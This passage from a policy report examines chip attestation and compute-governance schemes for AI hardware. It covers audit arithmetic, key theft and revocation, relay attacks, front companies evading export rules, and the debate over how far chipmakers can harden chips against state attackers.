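The chip does not interpret the number 83. It signs whatever fingerprint the server sends it, so the link to the account depends on the agent. A provider that replaced the agent could record a barred customer's work as the drug company's, so the server's processor has to sign a measurement of the agent. The drug company can also help if it can read its own lines in the log. It will notice if they list 80 chips when it rented 50, much as a cardholder notices a strange withdrawal on a bank statement.

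The audit compares the log with the invoice. If each of 50 chips answers 20 challenges a day, the log will have 30,000 lines after 30 days. Each line represents 1.2 chip-hours, so the invoice should show 36,000 chip-hours. If the log had only 24,000 lines, it would not support 7,200 of those hours. A provider that knew when the challenges would come could run other work between them, so the verifier should send them at irregular times.

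Large jobs are also harder to verify. Ansari, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet cover jobs that span several chips, and training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of them. The servers in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* already run all their attached Nvidia chips in a protected mode, so the limit may now be one server rather than one chip. The shared job number lets the verifier count the chips the provider assigned to one order, but it doesn't prove that they worked on the same model.

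### A thief extracts one chip's key

If someone opens one of the 10,000 chips and copies its attestation key, the theft affects 0.01 percent of the fleet, because the attacker has to start again on the next device, as with the Xbox One. If an outsider uses the copied key, the log will probably reveal it by showing the key in use in two places at once or more than 24 hours of work in a day.

A dishonest provider can avoid both signs by selling the chip and leaving a cheap computer in its place that signs on schedule with the copied key, so the log would look normal. An inspector who asked to see the chip would find the decoy, and a test that only a real AI chip could finish in time might also reveal it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that chips also record when they were on and off, and that operators explain every gap, since an attacker would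 usually have to switch a chip off to open it.

The harm from one stolen key depends on the scheme's purpose. Aarne and Petrie point out that it takes many compromised chips to break a rule on training large models, but perhaps only a few to break a rule on adapting or running a model. An attacker might need just one to steal a powerful model from protected hardware. A single stolen key does little harm to a record of who used 10,000 chips, but it could defeat a scheme that relied on the same chips to keep a model secret.

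The damage from revocation depends on how the maker issued the keys. In the earlier example a chip earned $30,000 over five years, or about $115 a week. If replacing a revoked key took a week, the provider would lose:

| How the maker issued keys | Chips cut off | Share of the fleet | Income lost in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key per chip | 1 | 0.01% | $115 |
| One key per 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 10% | $115,000 |
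| One key per 100,000 chips, as Android's rules suggested for phones | 10,000 | 100% | $1.15 million |

A regulator could revoke one chip's key on the day it learned of the theft. If a batch of chips shared a key, the regulator would have to shut down the whole provider and perhaps several others. It would probably hesitate, as Google does when a revocation would affect many phones, and the thief would gain time.

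### A thief steals the maker's signing key

The maker uses its signing key to certify every chip it sells, so theft of the key would affect all 10,000 chips and those of every other provider. The closest precedent is the master secret behind HDCP, the video encryption system, which a thief can use to calculate working secrets for devices that don't exist. A thief with the maker's key could likewise issue valid certificates for chips that don't exist.

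The regulator's list limits the damage because the verifier accepts only the 10,000 keys it recorded at enrollment. A thief would have to get imaginary chips onto the list. A provider working with the thief might report 500 chips as broken, sell them abroad and enroll 500 imaginary replacements. But the maker's sales records would not show the replacements, and an inspector would not find them in the racks.

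Recovery would be easier than it was for HDCP, provided that each chip had generated its own private key and never revealed it. The maker could create a new root certificate and sign the registered public keys again without replacing any chips. Google similarly changed the root for newer Android phones in 2026. If the maker had kept copies of the private keys and the thief had taken those too, the chips could never again produce trustworthy attestations.

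The maker might also be untrustworthy, for instance if its government ordered it to certify false chips. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", because the verifier still relies on the maker's endorsements. Aarne and Petrie propose that two rival blocs of countries each build a security processor for the same device, which would lock unless the two processors' outputs matched. One bloc's stolen or misused key would then not be enough on its own. In their illustrative estimate, security rises from 5 to 10 percent of the total cost.

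A saboteur in the factory could achieve something similar by building a weakness into the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that independent laboratories test one finished device in 1,000. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the laboratories would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one, but if only 200 were altered, the chance would be 18 percent. Aarne and Petrie would also distribute chips to buyers at random, so that the saboteur's partner could not order the altered batch.

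### The chip answers from somewhere else

A provider can deceive the verifier without opening any chips. Suppose it moves 2,000 of its registered chips, 20 percent of the fleet, to a building at the end of a 3,000 km cable and forwards each challenge to them. The chips are genuine, so their signatures are valid. This is a relay attack like the one that charged a stranger's ring purchase to a restaurant customer's bank card.

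Three things could reveal it:

- The answers would arrive about 30 ms late, because light in optical fiber needs that long for the round trip.
- An inspector would find empty racks.
- The electricity bill would be too low. If each chip drew 700 watts, the building would use 1.4 megawatts less than its log implied.

Timing is the cheapest of these checks. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers to time the answers would cost less than $1 million over several years, or at most $10 for each of the 100,000 chips that Nvidia's tool already covers. But the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says timing can place a chip within about 50 miles, which is too coarse to catch a short move.

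Avellar and Grunewald consider visits effective but so labor-intensive that inspectors should save them for high-risk exports. Video tours cost less, but a provider could stage them or use AI to generate the footage. Electricity records might help inspectors choose which sites to visit. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their power use and chip imports, according to The Vanguard USA.

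The network in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* ties each protected system to the network address from which it first attested. If the address changes, the system becomes inaccessible and the server's owner has to request a new one. This makes it harder to copy a system to another machine. It would do less against a provider that owned the buildings housing both machines and could send all its traffic through the registered address.

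None of these checks shows where the customer's work took place. A provider could leave every registered chip idle in its rack, still responding to the checks, and run the job on undeclared chips elsewhere. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could later repeat a short stretch of the training on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. The method is still at the research stage.

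### The customer is a front company

Account 117 belongs to a shell company with valid papers. It rents 700 chips, which is 7 percent of the fleet and just under the threshold of about 750 H100s in the new US export rule, and passes the results to a company that isn't allowed to rent the chips. The signatures are genuine and the log is accurate, so checking them would not reveal the arrangement. Criminals exploited the same weakness in card payments by opening fake merchant accounts.

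Only information from outside the scheme could reveal the front, such as who pays its bills, who owns its owner or where its staff log in from. The US rule tries to make suppliers look for this information. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule covers restricted companies' subsidiaries and any customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. If a data center refuses to share what it knows about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. That gives suppliers a reason to ask questions, but a well-prepared front company will be able to answer them.

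Documents also failed further up the supply chain. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that a Bloomberg investigation found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center, and that their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed it had shipped them to an unnamed Malaysian customer. A list of registered keys could have helped, since chips that left Malaysia would have stopped responding or started responding late.

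A front company can also spread its work across several providers. Ansari compares this to criminals who split up bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. He cites a calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. A regulator that pooled the providers' logs could add up the hours of accounts with a common owner, but it would first have to discover that the accounts shared an owner.

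The log becomes useful once someone discovers that a customer is a front. If account 117 used 700 chips for 30 days, it had 504,000 chip-hours. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, that is at most 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the level at which the EU's AI Act adds duties for developers. The regulator could work this out the same day, without reconstructing the usage from the provider's paperwork.

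### How the settings differ

| | Phone | Game console | Payment terminal | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to an attacker, per device | $1,000 from a successful fraud, in the earlier example | About $1,000 in copied games | £90,000 to £900,000 from copied cards, in the earlier example | $30,000 of computing over five years, in the earlier example; perhaps far more to a state |
| Number and location | Billions, in pockets | Millions, in homes | Millions, on shop counters | Hundreds of thousands in Nvidia's own cloud, mostly in large buildings |
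| Attackers' means | Small for hobbyists and fraudsters, larger for professionals | Small, with unlimited time | Those of organized criminals | From a smuggler's budget to a state laboratory's |
| Inspection | None | None | Merchants and service engineers see the device | Possible, if the operator or its government agrees |
| Updates | Owners can refuse, but servers can reject old versions | Consoles need them to go online | Makers must renew firmware approval every three years | Operators can delay them unless a verifier rejects old firmware |
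| Who pays when security fails | Banks and their customers | The maker, in lost royalties | Often the cardholder | Mostly people who neither made nor bought the chip |

An altered payment terminal can be worth more to a criminal than an AI chip, yet banks have kept terminals in use for decades, largely by finding altered ones quickly and refusing copied cards. Regulators could use the same approach with AI chips. They could also inspect devices more easily than Microsoft and Google can, because a few inspectors can sample 10,000 chips in one building, whereas consoles and phones are scattered among their users.

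Attackers' resources make the comparison much less favorable for AI chips. Neither phones nor consoles faced a state that wanted to defeat their protections in bulk. Payment terminals faced criminals who needed a quick profit, whereas a state might accept heavy losses to train one AI model.

The maker's incentives are also weaker. Microsoft lost royalties whenever a pirate copied a game, whereas Nvidia has already been paid when a smuggler moves one of its chips. In October 2026 the company called the known diversion of controlled products insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity, according to Infobae. The Chip Security Act would make suspected diversion harder to overlook by requiring chipmakers to report it to the government, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

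A payment processor that catches a dishonest merchant can cut off the merchant's payments. Nvidia has publicly rejected "kill switches" that would shut off a chip in the same way. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that locating a chip by signal delay needs no such switch, and the CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that rules out reading the act as requiring one. The scheme for the 200 customers doesn't need one either, but the penalty for a failed check would then have to come from a regulator, a court or a supplier that refuses further sales. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. Without an off-switch they can't, because the hardware can only report a problem.

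### Can chipmakers harden the chips in time?

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* makes the optimistic case. Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already have much of the required technology, and companies rely on it every day. The main gap is protection against a skilled attacker who possesses the chip. CNAS expected chipmakers to close most of the gaps with moderate effort by extending existing features. It considered tamper evidence and tamper-proofing the hardest part, and estimated that leading firms could develop them in 18 months to four years.

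Under the plan, governments could act before the hardware was finished. Chipmakers could first send a firmware update that tied exported chips to an early form of operating license, then make new chips tamper-evident and harden later generations further. The Commerce Department would allow exports to riskier countries only as the chips' security improved. Officials would test the chips by organizing attacks on them and offering a public prize for finding flaws. Only a few allied countries would need to cooperate, because they control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. The government would promise chipmakers access to certain export markets if they added the features.

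Three months later the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) disputed the comparison with consumer devices. He agreed that the iPhone's Secure Enclave had largely held up. But he argued that anyone trying to defeat export controls would invest far more than people who jailbreak phones, so governments should assume that such an attacker will find and exploit any flaw.

Rohlf thinks a state could exploit weaknesses in the mechanism whether it is built in hardware or software. Security circuits take up chip space that could hold computing circuits, and a state that can buy many chips can usually overcome the chips' physical defenses. Software is cheaper and easier to change, but protected software often has the same kinds of bugs as ordinary operating systems. A state could copy the firmware and study it, or steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. Patches may not help much, because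 the attacker has the chip and decides whether to install them.

Rohlf concludes that the mechanism must be nearly perfect and that each bypass must cost as much as the last. A software bug that opens every chip makes the attack cheap however many chips the attacker has, but the cost rises with every chip if the attacker has to build special equipment and extract a different key from each one. Rohlf adds that every chip powerful enough to fall under the controls needs the mechanism, since an attacker will otherwise use chips without it. He notes that China had signaled plans for more than 18 semiconductor projects in 2024 alone.

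The phones support Rohlf's first point, since professionals broke into the newest iPhone on the day it went on sale, when no public jailbreak existed for recent models. His rule about costs matches the earlier formula's requirement that v stay high, but a constant cost per chip is not enough on its own. At $5,000 a chip, a state with $1 billion could open 200,000 chips, 20 times as many as the provider has. It would have more trouble with labor and secrecy than with money. At the earlier rate of one chip per technician per day, the work would occupy 800 technicians for a year.

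Later writers reject Rohlf's demand for near-perfection. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a mechanism can be valuable even if people can evade it, as long as evasion becomes more expensive. Ansari uses similar reasoning to argue for tamper-evident chips rather than chips that nobody can open.

Aarne and Petrie concede much of Rohlf's case. They expect existing commercial security to be too weak for international agreements, because chipmakers rush new products to market and buyers can't judge how secure those products are. They would use open designs or develop new ones jointly, and support them with a registry, random inspections, cameras and intelligence agencies. They would drop the registry only if the chips were perfectly tamper-proof, could always block violations, and faced no competition from chips without the mechanism. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also treats tamper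 protection inside the chip as one layer that backs up others, such as tamper-evident server casings and cameras.

These replies work best for the provider with 200 customers, which has a known address and needs its suppliers and customers to trust it. Inspectors can visit, so a bypass has to get past them as well as the verifier. Rohlf's argument is stronger for smuggled chips in a country that admits no inspectors, where the hardware is the only obstacle to an attacker.

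His point about chips without the mechanism is harder to answer. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing AI chips, which they consider feasible because a few multinational companies hold most of them and already keep export records. They admit that a census could not rule out a secret government data center. A country that makes its own chips can also leave the mechanism out. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up the rival country's own chip industry.

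The time since the CNAS estimate doesn't settle the dispute. Counted from January 2024, the estimated range of 18 months to four years runs from July 2025 to January 2028. In April 2026, Ansari still listed attestation that could withstand attacks by a state among the technologies that need research and development. CNAS had assumed a sustained effort by the leading chipmakers, so the delay may reflect a lack of effort rather than the difficulty of the work. Ansari also notes that researchers repeatedly found new flaws in SGX, Intel's older protected environment, which suggests that chipmakers would have to keep hardening secure chips after the first ones went on sale.
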